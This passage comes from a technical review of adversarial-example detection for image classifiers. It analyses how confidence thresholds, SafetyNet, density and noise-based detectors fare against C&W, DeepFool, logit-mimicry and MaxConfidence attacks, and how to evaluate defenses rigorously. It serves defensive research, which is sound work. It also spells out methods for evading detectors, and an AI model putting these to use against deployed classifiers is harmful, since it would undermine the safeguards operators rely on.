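Low confidence doesn't always mean that an attack stopped early. Ozbulak and colleagues also raised the logits of two wrong classes together. If these reach 500.4 and 500 while all the other logits stay much lower, the classifier's confidence is only 60%. In their ImageNet experiment, the average confidence stayed near 60% while the logits climbed and more of the images also fooled a second network. A confidence threshold can catch such an image, and so can a limit on the largest logit. A limit on the margin between the top two logits would miss it, because that margin is only 0.4.

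### SafetyNet's two tests

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, built a detector of excess, saw which attacks it missed, and added a test for low confidence to catch them. Their main detector reads a late layer of the classifier. The units in this layer output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Lu and colleagues reduce each unit's output to a coarse level, either two levels or four, so that each image produces a code. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for separating two groups, then compares the image's code c with stored codes c_i from clean and adversarial images:

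f(c) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−‖c − c_i‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here y_i labels the group a stored code belongs to, α_i is the code's weight, b is a constant, and σ sets how near two codes must be to count as similar. When σ is small, only very close codes contribute, so the function is almost flat nearly everywhere. This leaves an attacker little slope to follow, and the coarse levels hide the slope further.

The tests used a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and VGG19 for ImageNet. Wrong answers with high confidence tended to come with more abnormal codes, which the SVM caught more easily. DeepFool was harder to catch because it changes the image only enough to flip the label. More iterations would have made the classifier more confident in the wrong answer, but would also have made the attack easier to detect.

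They therefore added a rule that divides the runner-up's probability by the winner's and rejects the image if the ratio exceeds 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on ImageNet. Because the ratio equals e^(−m), where m is the margin, these limits require margins of at least 1.39 and 0.69. The dog image from the attack that stopped at the flip has a ratio of 0.90, which is above both limits, while the clean cat's ratio of 0.05 is below both.

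Lu and colleagues then ran gradient attacks against the classifier and the detector at the same time. For comparison, they did the same with a rival detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier. The "Top-5 DeepFool" attack has to push the image out of the classifier's original top five classes. The table gives the share of images that the ratio rule rejected, and each column names the detector that the attacker was also trying to fool.

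| Images | CIFAR-10, SVM | CIFAR-10, rival | ImageNet, SVM | ImageNet, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.22% | 7.22% | 10.98% | 10.98% |
| L0 attack | 43.58% | 3.98% | 14.26% | 25.21% |
| L2 attack | 53.96% | 5.50% | 43.89% | 28.55% |
| Fast sign attack | 45.46% | 37.73% | 49.55% | 51.80% |
| DeepFool | 63.22% | 63.22% | 95.51% | 95.51% |
| Top-5 DeepFool | – | – | 51.90% | 51.84% |

Clean images had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. The rule rejects 7% and 11% of them, respectively, in addition to those the SVM rejects. Rejecting this many clean images is a serious drawback for most uses.

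The next table gives the share of attempts that ended with a wrong label and no detection, with and without the ratio rule.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, SVM alone | CIFAR-10, with ratio rule | ImageNet, SVM alone | ImageNet, with ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 19.73% | 9.86% | 25.15% | 23.19% |
| L2 | 18.70% | 7.32% | 26.40% | 15.05% |
| Fast sign | 6.86% | 3.41% | 12.97% | 8.26% |
| DeepFool | 22.01% | 8.32% | 45.26% | 2.32% |
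| Top-5 DeepFool | – | – | 30.08% | 15.52% |

On ImageNet, DeepFool was the most successful attack against the SVM alone and the least successful once the ratio rule was added. Stopping near the boundary helped it pass the SVM's test for abnormal codes but made it more likely to fail the ratio rule's test for low confidence.

Some of the low percentages reflect failed attacks rather than good detection. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of the L2 attempts against the SVM never changed the label. Of those that did, 63% got past the SVM alone and 25% got past both tests.

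The test of the ratio rule was also easy, because the attacker was trying to fool the SVM but not the rule. For each attack, the total share of mislabelled images is the same with and without the rule, apart from rounding, so Lu and colleagues evidently scored the same images twice. These results provide little evidence of how the rule would perform against an attacker who also aims for an acceptable ratio.

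One attack reached an acceptable ratio anyway. The L0 images that Lu and colleagues made against the SVM on ImageNet had an average confidence of 77%, close to the 82% average for clean images, and the ratio rule rejected only slightly more of them than of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the L0 and L2 attacks against the rival detector reached average confidences of 96% and 97%, above the clean average, and the rule rejected a smaller share of these images than of clean ones. Low confidence was therefore a side effect of fooling the SVM in most of these tests, and not every detector of excess will force it on an attacker.

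### Whether a pair of tests leaves a gap

A detector that rejects images whose margin is too small or too large can't catch an attack that stops between the two limits. If each limit rejects 1% of clean images, the other 98% lie between them, and an adversarial image in that range passes too. An attacker can normally reach that range because logits change continuously as the pixels change. An attack that gradually raises the margin from 0.1 to 80 passes through every value in between.

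Using two different scores gives the defender a better chance. By the time the classifier is confident enough for the image to pass one test, the image may already fail the other. SafetyNet relies on this, and so does Chen and colleagues' combined detector, which uses both the pixels and the gradient of −ln(confidence) with respect to the image.

That gradient is largest when confidence is low. Its value at each losing class's logit is that class's probability, and its value at the winner's logit is the winner's probability minus 1. The values for cat, dog and fox are 0.45, −0.51 and 0.06 for the attack that stopped at the flip, and shrink to 0.05, −0.06 and 0.02 for the attack that continued. As the confidence signal fades, the detector has to rely more on traces in the pixels. Its high detection rates on DDN and C&W don't show how well this works against an adaptive attacker, since the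 standard versions of those attacks aren't designed to evade a detector.

Miller and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it. They expected an adversarial image to produce internal activations that were too atypical of the class the classifier chose and too typical of another class, probably the true one. The detector measures the KL divergence Σ P ln(P/Q), where P contains the probabilities of these two classes under a model of normal activations and Q contains the classifier's probabilities for them.

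This measure can also favor an attacker who stops early. Suppose the internal activity suggests cat over dog by 80% to 20%. If the classifier predicts dog with 90% confidence, the divergence is 1.36. If it predicts dog with only 52% confidence, the divergence is 0.22, because a nearly even prediction hardly contradicts the evidence for cat.

In their C&W tests on CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied the weight the attack gave to causing an error relative to keeping the change small. At the lowest weight, the detector's AUROC was only 71%, but just 31% of attempts changed the label. Raising the weight made the attack succeed more often but also made it easier to detect. At a stronger setting, the detector caught 81% of attacks with a 12% false positive rate.

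The attacker who knew the detector did best between these extremes. With the false positive rate at 14%, at most about 25% of attempts both changed the label and escaped detection. That is the best result here for a combined test against an adaptive attacker. But the attack simply went through the image one colour value at a time, changed each by a fixed step, and kept the changes that helped, so a better search might succeed more often.

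A combined test that Roth and colleagues proposed in 2019 held up much less well. Their detector adds random noise to the image and measures how much of the predicted class's lead over each other class disappears. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained why this catches both kinds of standard attack. Some invented numbers show the pattern:

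| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Attack stopped at the boundary | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 |
| Attack pushed as far as possible | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Attack matched to a clean image | 10 | 9 | 1 |

An image near the boundary changes label when noise pushes it back across. A PGD image starts with an abnormally large lead, so its lead can fall more under noise. To evade the test, an attacker needs an image that has an ordinary lead and withstands noise about as well as a clean image does.

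Tramèr and colleagues made such images by changing the attacked image until all its logits came close to those of a clean image from another class. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255, this always fooled the classifier. The basic detector caught 17% of the images, and a version that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%, compared with the 71.4% claimed in the original paper. When they also averaged over noise while making the images, detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate.

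In a linear classifier, the lead determines the distance to the boundary, which determines how much noise the image can withstand. An attacker who matches a clean image's lead therefore matches its noise resistance too. The relationship is less exact in a deep network, but copying the lead evidently still gave the attacker most of the noise resistance. Copying the lead would also defeat the other tests that use only logits, including SafetyNet's ratio rule and the interquartile threshold, because an image with the same logits as a clean one has the same confidence, margin and ratio.

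*Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes a similar attack, called logit mimicry. A detector trained on mimicry examples caught most of them, but an attack that targeted the new detector got past it. The researchers then alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it, using 1,000 new adversarial images and 1,000 clean ones in each round. At the end, the attack could still find images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

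These defeats were on ordinary classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues thought copying logits would probably fail on a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, because earlier work had found it hard to make such a classifier produce another class's logits for an image. They left open how well the detector would work on this kind of classifier and whether a different attack would break it.

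## What happens when the attacker chooses the confidence?

An attacker can pass a confidence threshold by making the wrong class's logit exceed the others by a wide enough margin, without copying a clean image's logits. The C&W attack lets the attacker set that margin directly, which is why Wiyatno and colleagues weren't sure that the softmax detector would work against it.

### The attack term by term

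Carlini and Wagner designed three versions of their attack, one for each of the three measures of distance. The L2 version looks for the change δ to an image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The term ‖δ‖² is the squared L2 norm of the change to the image. In f, t is the target class, and the difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. The difference is positive until the target's logit is the highest, and then it is negative, so lowering it moves the image towards the decision boundary and then across it into the target class.

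The −κ sets a floor. Once the target leads by kappa, f stays at −κ however much further the lead grows. As *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) puts it, the term no longer contributes. Only the distance term is left, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The two terms balance where the margin equals kappa. (The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. It does this by writing each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which can't leave that range, and searching over w.)

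Take the cat photograph again, where cat leads dog by 3. Suppose that each 0.1 of L2 distance, spent in the best direction, moves the margin by 1 in dog's favour. For a change of size d, the attack then minimizes

d² + c · max(3 − 10d, −κ)

Without the floor, the minimum is at d = 5c. With c at 0.02, the attack moves the image by 0.1, and the label is still cat. With c at 0.12, it moves the image by 0.6, and dog leads by 3. With c at 1, it would move the image by 5 and dog would lead by 47, but the floor set by kappa = 3 stops it at 0.6.

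In this straight-line example, every c from 0.12 upwards gives the same result. On a real network, a large c makes the margin term outweigh the distance term in the early steps, so the search can end at an image that is more distorted than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. They run a binary search with twenty values of c and up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each. In their MNIST test, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but with more distortion.

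For kappa to have any effect, the search must count an attack as successful only when the margin reaches kappa. With c at 0.08, the example ends with dog ahead by 1. If any flipped label counted as success, the search would end at an even smaller c and return a low-confidence image, whatever kappa the attacker had chosen.

### Why the loss uses logits

The attack could have compared probabilities instead of logits, but then no single value of c would suit the whole search. With two classes, the slope of the target's probability p with respect to its margin is p(1 − p). When the target's logit is 10 below the other class's, the slope is 0.000045. At the boundary it is 0.25, about 5,500 times as steep. A c large enough to start the search would therefore be thousands of times too large near the boundary. Logits change at a much steadier rate, so one c can work throughout.

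Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on MNIST. Two of them differed only in that one used logits and the other used probabilities. Both subtracted the target's score from the highest score among the other classes and replaced negative results with zero. With randomly chosen targets, the logit version succeeded on 100% of images and the probability version on 44%. When they counted only the hardest target for each image, the results were 100% and 18%. Someone who tested the network with only the probability version might have concluded that most images were safe from targeted attacks.

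### Kappa is a demanded margin

With only two classes, the margin determines the confidence exactly. The last column shows the distance in the example above, where the wrong class's score starts 3 below the correct class's.

| Kappa | Confidence in the wrong class | Runner-up's probability | L2 distance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.5 |
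| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 1.3 |

The same margin can give a lower confidence when there are more classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an attacker who expects a 90% threshold can reach it by setting kappa to 4.4, with no other change to the attack.

At kappa = 0 the attack behaves like an early-stopping attack, although its loop may run for thousands of steps after the label first flips. The distance term keeps pulling the image back to the boundary. (*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* uses 0.01 for its lowest setting, which gives a confidence of 50.2% with two classes and avoids an exact tie. Its highest setting is infinity, which removes the floor altogether.)

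So a detector's success "against C&W" means little unless we know the value of kappa. Carlini and Wagner used 0 for their main results, and later researchers often kept the attack's defaults. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) kept them in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, which tested a detector that smooths the image slightly and measures how much the class probabilities change. The detector reached an AUROC of 99.5% on MNIST and 87.1% on CIFAR-10. An image that has barely crossed the decision boundary is easy to push back, and the paper notes that the defense is so effective partly because the attack aims to change the image as little as possible.

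### The sweep from 0 to 4

In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) set kappa to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. (This is a different team from the Liang, Li and Srikant who worked on foreign inputs.) The paper reports that the resulting examples had confidences from about 50% to over 90%, which agrees with the two-class table's range of 50% to 98% over the same settings.

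The sweep covered 1,000 MNIST digits and 100 ImageNet photographs of zebras, pandas and cabs, which the attack altered to fool the Inception v3 network. Liang and colleagues give a single range of confidences for both datasets, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from each. A margin of 4 guarantees a confidence of at least about 86% on MNIST, which has ten classes, but far less on ImageNet, because hundreds of other classes may each have a little probability.

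Their detector doesn't use confidence. It removes noise from the image and rejects it if the label changes. The results on MNIST still show a small effect of kappa:

| Kappa | Attacks caught | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 984 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 984 | 11 |
| 1 | 983 | 12 |
| 2 | 979 | 16 |
| 4 | 959 | 36 |

On ImageNet the detector caught every successful attack at every setting, which a confidence threshold probably would not have done. Going by the two-class table, a 90% threshold would catch essentially every attack on MNIST up to a kappa of 2 but could miss most of them at 4. Liang and colleagues had the images they needed to test a threshold but didn't report such a test.

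A kappa of 4 is also modest. Carlini and Wagner raised kappa from 0 to 40 on MNIST to see how often an example made for one network would fool another. The rate rose steadily and came close to 100% at a kappa of about 20. Reaching a similar rate against a network protected by defensive distillation took a kappa of 40. With two classes, a margin of 20 leaves the runner-up with about two billionths of the probability, so such examples far exceed any confidence threshold.

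### Hendrycks and Gimpel attack their own detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't claim that their softmax detector was unbeatable. In the appendix to their 2016 paper, they tried to make adversarial images with a typical softmax distribution, and mostly succeeded.

They took correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and computed KL(p‖u), the divergence of the class probabilities from the uniform distribution. Call its mean μ and its standard deviation σ. They then ran an iterative attack with steps of 1/255 and required the finished image to have a divergence within a distance r of μ. To enforce this, they added logarithmic barriers to the loss, terms of the form

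−ln(μ + r − KL) − ln(KL − μ + r)

Each logarithm goes to minus infinity at one edge of the permitted band, so the loss grows without bound as the image approaches either edge. The attack had 1,000 steps to succeed.

| Permitted distance from μ | L1 change | L2 change | L-infinity change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 23.4 | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| σ | 32.3 | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| ½σ | 30.9 | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
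| ¼σ | 44.2 | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

(L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values.)

Hendrycks and Gimpel concede that attackers can already bypass the detector, but they defend it by arguing that an image must be changed more to evade it, which makes the image "less pathological". An adversarial image is pathological because a tiny change causes a large error. If evasion requires bigger changes, the detector is of some use even when it fails to reject the image.

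In one sense this must be true, because adding a requirement can never make the smallest successful change smaller. But the size of the increase is what matters, and the table is a poor guide to it.

Neither the L2 change nor the success rate changes steadily as the band narrows. Narrowing it from σ to ½σ reduced the L2 change from 1.38 to 1.08, and narrowing it again to ¼σ raised the success rate from 63% to 70%. The L2 change may have dropped only because the harder images failed and were left out of the average. The rise in success is more informative, because any image within ¼σ of the mean is also within ½σ. If both runs used the same clean images, the search at ½σ missed solutions that existed for at least 7% of them. If they used different images, the difference could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't say how many images there were.

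The L2 column is also suspect. Since no colour value changes by more than the L-infinity amount, the squared L2 change can't exceed the L1 change times the L-infinity change. The same limit applies to averages. In the last row the product is 44.2 × 0.153 = 6.76, so the average L2 change can be at most 2.60, but the table gives 2.82. The printed figures therefore can't all be average distances. The column may hold squared distances, though this is only a guess. If it does, the real distances rise from about 0.66 to between 1.04 and 1.68, which is by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 instead of 2.5 to 6.6.

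### How much of the cost comes from a weak attack

The experiment made evasion look harder than it is. The detector rejects an image only when its divergence is too low, but the barriers also rule out a divergence that is too high. If the clean values followed a bell curve, about 80% of clean images would fall outside a band of ¼σ on either side of the mean, so a detector that strict would be unusable.

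Barriers are also badly suited to this search. For an image's label to change gradually from cat to dog, the image has to pass through a tie between the top two classes. At a tie neither class can have more than 50%, so with ten classes the divergence is at most ln 10 − ln 2 = 1.61, while a certain prediction has the maximum of 2.30. If the permitted band lies above 1.61, as it probably does on a confident classifier, a gradual path to the wrong label has to leave the band, which the barrier prevents. The attack could get across only by jumping the gap in one step. The C&W attack avoids this problem because it constrains only the final image, so the search can pass through any confidence on the way.

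The divergence depends on probabilities, too, so its slope almost vanishes once the classifier is nearly certain. Hendrycks and Gimpel also gave the size of the change a weight of only 0.001 in the loss, which probably did little to keep the image close to the original.

Their paper also used the same kind of barrier to attack their pixel-pattern detector. This detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses images as components ordered from most to least variable, and looks for unusual variation in the last components. With the barriers in place, the search produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images.

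Carlini and Wagner tested that detector in their 2017 study of ten detection methods and broke it. On MNIST, the detector relied on the border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits and slightly brighter in attacked ones. An attack that changed only the earlier components left no trace it could detect. On CIFAR-10, attacked and clean images had no detectable difference to begin with. The barrier search had therefore failed because it was weak, which is little evidence that the detector was robust.

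The study didn't test the softmax detector, so it provides only indirect evidence against confidence thresholds. It does show that results depend heavily on the attacker's choice of loss.

One of the ten detectors runs the classifier thirty times with random units switched off (dropout) and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack included this variation in its loss, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The variation is computed from probabilities, so once again no value of c worked well. Their second attack instead used the ordinary logit loss, averaged over many copies of the network with different random units switched off. It beat the same detector 98% of the time, so testing with only the first attack would have made the detector look much stronger than it is.

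The study of ten detectors also gives a better estimate of how much a strong attack must change an input to evade detection. The table shows the average L2 change needed to fool an undefended network and the change needed to fool both the network and its detector.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
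| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of the last hidden layer's outputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Variation under dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Most of these detectors make attacks somewhat harder, which supports Hendrycks and Gimpel's general principle, but how much harder depends on the attacker's method. One defense in the study blurs the image before classifying it. An attacker who raises the confidence until the example survives the blur needs about three times the distortion, while one who treats the blur as an extra layer and attacks the combined network needs no more distortion than without the blur.

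The straight-line example gives a rough estimate of how much further an attacker must go to pass a confidence threshold. If the wrong class's logit starts M below the top one, reaching a margin of κ takes (M + κ)/M times the distance needed to flip the label. To look as confident as the clean image did, the attacker needs a κ of at most M, so the distance at most doubles. On their CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of 0.33 to reach a random target with κ at 0, which doubles to 0.66. Real networks aren't linear, and the rival class may change along the way, so the distance still has to be measured at each κ. But the estimate suggests that a large part of the increase in Hendrycks and Gimpel's table comes from their method of attack.

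### Would anyone notice the extra change?

Hendrycks and Gimpel say that image quality must decline, but they report only distances. They don't show the images that evade detection or ask anyone to look at them.

An L2 distance is easier to picture as a typical change per colour value. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so the typical change is the L2 distance divided by √3,072. It is shown here on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

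| CIFAR-10 attack | L2 change | Typical change per colour value |
|---|---|---|
| C&W, random target, kappa 0 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Straight-line estimate for evading a threshold | 0.66 | 3 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, no limit | 0.43 | 2 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, band of ½σ | 1.08 | 5 |
| Carlini and Wagner, evading the dropout detector | 1.1 | 5 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, band of σ | 1.38 | 6 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, band of ¼σ | 2.82 | 13 |

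Carlini and Wagner describe their change of 1.1 as entirely imperceptible and print examples, though they didn't test this on viewers. The distance for the ½σ band is within 1.1, and the distance for the σ band is only a little above it. Only the 2.82, if it is a true distance, is well above 1.1. It would mean a typical change of 13 levels, which could show up as grain in a clear sky, though not necessarily in fur or grass. However, 2.82 can't be right as an average distance, and it belongs to a band that no working detector would enforce.

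The attacker's changes are easier to see on MNIST, because the digits have a plain black background. Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice changes of about 3.7 to 3.8. They warn that MNIST results often fail to carry over to CIFAR-10, and this seems to be true of visibility.

A visible change to an image helps protect a system only if someone checks the images. Liang and colleagues note that a person would immediately spot attacks that alter a few pixels drastically, but that these attacks still work where no person checks. A classifier that sorts millions of uploads would run without such checks. For that kind of system, the extra distortion matters only if it exceeds a limit that the system itself enforces.

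### Confidence as half of a pair

Hendrycks and Gimpel fall back on combining detectors. They accept that an attacker can evade any single narrow measure, but hope that several together will force increasingly conspicuous changes. The best support for including confidence in such a combination comes from *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which pairs a confidence score with a density score. The density score measures how close the network's internal response to an image is to its responses to known clean images.

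The paper's adaptive attack is a version of C&W that also tries to raise the density score. With kappa at 0, it fooled the density detector but not the confidence score, as one would expect from an attack that stops at the boundary. With kappa at 5, no example on MNIST or CIFAR-10 reached the attack's target density, either for an ordinary network or for one trained with the paper's method. The paper concludes that the attack has difficulty fooling both scores at once. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that more confident examples could be detected from abnormal activity inside the network.

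A failure rate of 100% is hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's results for a similar density detector. On MNIST, they evaded it by making an ordinary adversarial example and then increasing its density in a separate search. On CIFAR-10, they didn't need the second search, because 80% of their ordinary adversarial examples already had a higher density than the clean images they came from. Both results could be right, because the networks differed and Carlini and Wagner's examples didn't also have to be classified with high confidence. But *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* compares only two values of kappa. With two classes, a kappa of 3 already gives 95% confidence, and an attacker would look between 0 and 5 for a value that evades both detectors.

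## Which attack is the right test of a confidence threshold?

Raising kappa in steps shows how well a threshold works against several attackers, but not which attacker is the worst. The detector accepts every image whose confidence reaches the threshold, so if the attacker has a budget (a limit on the size of the change), the most dangerous version of an image is the one with the highest confidence in any wrong class. An attack that optimizes for something else may miss that version and make the detector look better than it is.

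### The maximum-confidence attack

Call the right class y, and let p_j(x′) be the probability that the classifier gives class j on a changed image x′. The quantity to find is

M(x) = max p_j(x′), over all x′ within the budget and all j ≠ y

Suppose the threshold t is above 50%. If M(x) is at least t, some permitted version of the image gives a wrong class a probability of at least t. That is more than half, so the wrong class is the predicted label and the detector accepts it. If M(x) is below t, no permitted version can produce an accepted error. The system therefore fails on an image exactly when M(x) is at least t, and a single search for M(x) gives the answer for every threshold above 50%.

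In 2018, Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot built an attack called MaxConfidence based on this argument. The documentation for the *attacks module* of CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, states that if the underlying optimizer is optimal, the procedure gives the optimal failure rate for every threshold above 0.5. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) adds that an attacker working on a single image doesn't need to know the threshold.

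With PGD as the underlying optimizer, the attack works like this:

1. Pick a wrong class j and a random starting point within the budget.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases ln p_j.
3. If the step has left the budget, move the image back to the nearest permitted point.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, without stopping when the label flips.
5. Do the same for every other wrong class, and keep the image with the highest wrong-class probability.

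PGD has no distance term, so it doesn't need the constant c that the C&W attack must search for. It also uses only the direction of the classifier's gradient and sets the step size separately.

The 50% condition is easy to overlook, but it matters for any classifier whose clean images often score below 50%. Suppose the budget allows only two versions of a cat photograph. The first gives cat 50%, dog 45% and fox 5%, and the second gives cat 31%, dog 40% and fox 29%. The search for the highest wrong-class probability returns the first version, which the classifier still labels "cat". With a threshold of 35%, the attack misses an accepted error, because the second version is labelled "dog" with 40% confidence. Searching only among mislabelled images makes the argument hold for any threshold, but the search is harder.

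### Why an ordinary untargeted attack falls short

Targeting each wrong class in turn is slow, and it is tempting to run PGD once and just push the right class down. But suppose the budget allows these two versions:

| Version | Cat | Dog | Fox | −ln p(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 4.6 |
| B | 10% | 88% | 2% | 2.3 |

The usual untargeted attack maximizes the last column, so even a perfect optimizer would return A. A threshold of 80% accepts B but rejects A, which makes A harmless.

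Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations of defenses used inconsistent losses, so an attack could fail even if the optimizer found the loss's true optimum. For a confidence detector, the untargeted loss is inconsistent, but the highest wrong-class probability is consistent when the threshold is above 50%.

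The untargeted loss also works poorly on very confident classifiers, because its slope with respect to the logit of the correct class, cat, is 1 − p(cat), which is nearly zero when the classifier is certain of the cat. At the same point, the slope of ln p(dog) with respect to the dog logit is 1 − p(dog), which is close to 1. The targeted search can therefore make progress from points where the untargeted search may stall.

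### Three questions an attack can answer

DeepFool, DDN and C&W with kappa at 0 search for the smallest change that flips the label. C&W with a higher kappa searches for the smallest change that passes a threshold, and MaxConfidence searches for the highest confidence within a budget.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of attack matters. There are four clean images and two classes, and we assume as before that each 0.1 of L2 distance moves the margin by 1. The confidence threshold is 90%, which requires a margin of 2.2, and the attacker's L2 budget is 0.8.

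| Image | Right class's lead | Clean confidence | Smallest change that flips the label | Smallest change that passes | Highest wrong-class probability within 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 0.30 | 0.52 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 7 | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 10 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 1.22 | 11.9% |

A researcher who tests the detector with the smallest flip gets adversarial versions of images 1, 2 and 3, each with a confidence barely above 50%. The detector rejects all three and accepts all four clean images. Its AUROC is 100% and its false positive rate is zero, so a paper could report perfect detection.

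With the same budget, MaxConfidence gets images 1 and 2 past the threshold, so the system fails on half of its inputs. Without the threshold, the classifier would have mislabelled three of the four. The threshold therefore reduces the failure rate from 75% to 50%, whereas the test with the smallest flip made the rate appear to fall to zero.

Searching for the smallest change that passes gives the same results as MaxConfidence in this example, since images 1 and 2 need a change of less than 0.8 and images 3 and 4 need more. The two searches agree in general because an image can pass within a budget exactly when the highest wrong-class confidence available within that budget reaches the threshold. They differ only in what the researcher holds fixed. Fixing the threshold shows how much distortion evasion requires, while fixing the budget covers all thresholds above 50% at once.

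*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) describes searching for the smallest change that flips the label as more realistic than using a fixed amount of change. This makes sense for a bare classifier, where the attacker only needs to cross the decision boundary. But a system that rejects low-confidence images will reject an image that has just crossed the boundary, so the distance that matters is the distance to the edge of the accepted region.

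A researcher can measure the smallest flip unintentionally. In CleverHans, the C&W attack's confidence setting, kappa, defaults to 0. The library also offers a helper function that can stop as soon as the loss passes a set value. The stated reason for stopping, that a longer search may bounce back to a point where the attack fails, is sensible. But when testing a confidence detector, it is better to continue the search and keep the best image found.

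### The curve of success against failure

A defender can usually reduce failures by rejecting more images, so Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed plotting the trade-off between success and failure, with one point for each threshold. The success rate is the share of clean images that the system accepts and labels correctly. The failure rate is the share of attacked images that it accepts and labels wrongly. Success is on the vertical axis and failure on the horizontal axis, so a good system's curve runs close to the upper left corner.

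The four invented images give these points:

| Threshold | Success on clean images | Failure, smallest flip | Failure, MaxConfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 97% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 99.5% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The detector looks ideal when tested with the smallest perturbation that flips the label, but it stops every MaxConfidence attack only at a threshold that also rejects half of the clean images.

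This curve avoids some of the choices that make AUROC figures hard to compare. An AUROC usually covers only the attacks that changed the label, so it doesn't measure how many failed. The success and failure rates both count every test image. That includes images the model misclassifies without an attack, which are the easiest targets because the wrong class is already ahead and only its confidence has to rise. The main measure in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) likewise counts any error that gets past the threshold, adversarial or not. With the threshold at zero, this measure is the ordinary error rate under attack.

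### When the optimizer isn't optimal

No practical optimizer is guaranteed to find M(x) on a deep network, so an attack may fail only because its search was poor. A successful attack does prove that the system can fail on that image. The measured failure rate is therefore a lower bound, and the researcher's job is to push it as high as possible.

An easy way to strengthen the test is to combine attacks image by image. Goodfellow gives an example with two attacks and two images, where each attack fools the classifier on a different image. Each attack has a 50% success rate, so reporting only the stronger one also gives 50%, but an attacker who tries both on every image succeeds on 100%. With n attacks that each fool a different one of n images, the best single attack succeeds on only 1/n of the images, while the combination still succeeds on all of them.

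For a confidence detector, combining attacks means running all of them from several starting points and keeping, for each image, the version with the highest confidence in a wrong class. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* does this and describes it as a significantly stronger evaluation than those in related work. Averaging over attacks, or reporting each one separately, tests the detector against an attacker who doesn't pick the strongest attack for each image.

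Goodfellow demonstrated the effect on an MNIST classifier that was somewhat resistant to attack, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. PGD with 1,000 steps produced a worse curve for the defender than PGD with 40. Adding random noise as a third attack and combining all three changed the curve only slightly, but using several random starts per attack made the combined attack stronger again. He recommends publishing only the strongest combined curve as evidence for a defense, because a reader who sees all the curves may judge the model by the most flattering one.

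Real attackers can be weaker than this. Someone who doesn't know the image in advance may not have time for many searches, and a service could ban accounts that seem to be testing attacks. But anyone with a copy of the model can run the searches privately and submit only the best result.

The classifier's own confidence can also misdirect an attack's search. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studied text classifiers, including versions made extremely confident or extremely unsure by rescaling their logits. Rescaling never changes which class wins, so these models were exactly as easy to fool as the originals. Yet they scored better under attack, which the paper attributes to disruption of the attack's search. Text attacks swap words or characters instead of adjusting pixels, so the details differ for images, but the defensively distilled networks of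 2016 seemed robust because of a similar effect. If a defense changes the scale of the logits, the attacker should undo the scaling during the search and restore it only to measure the final confidence.

### A detector that needed a different attack

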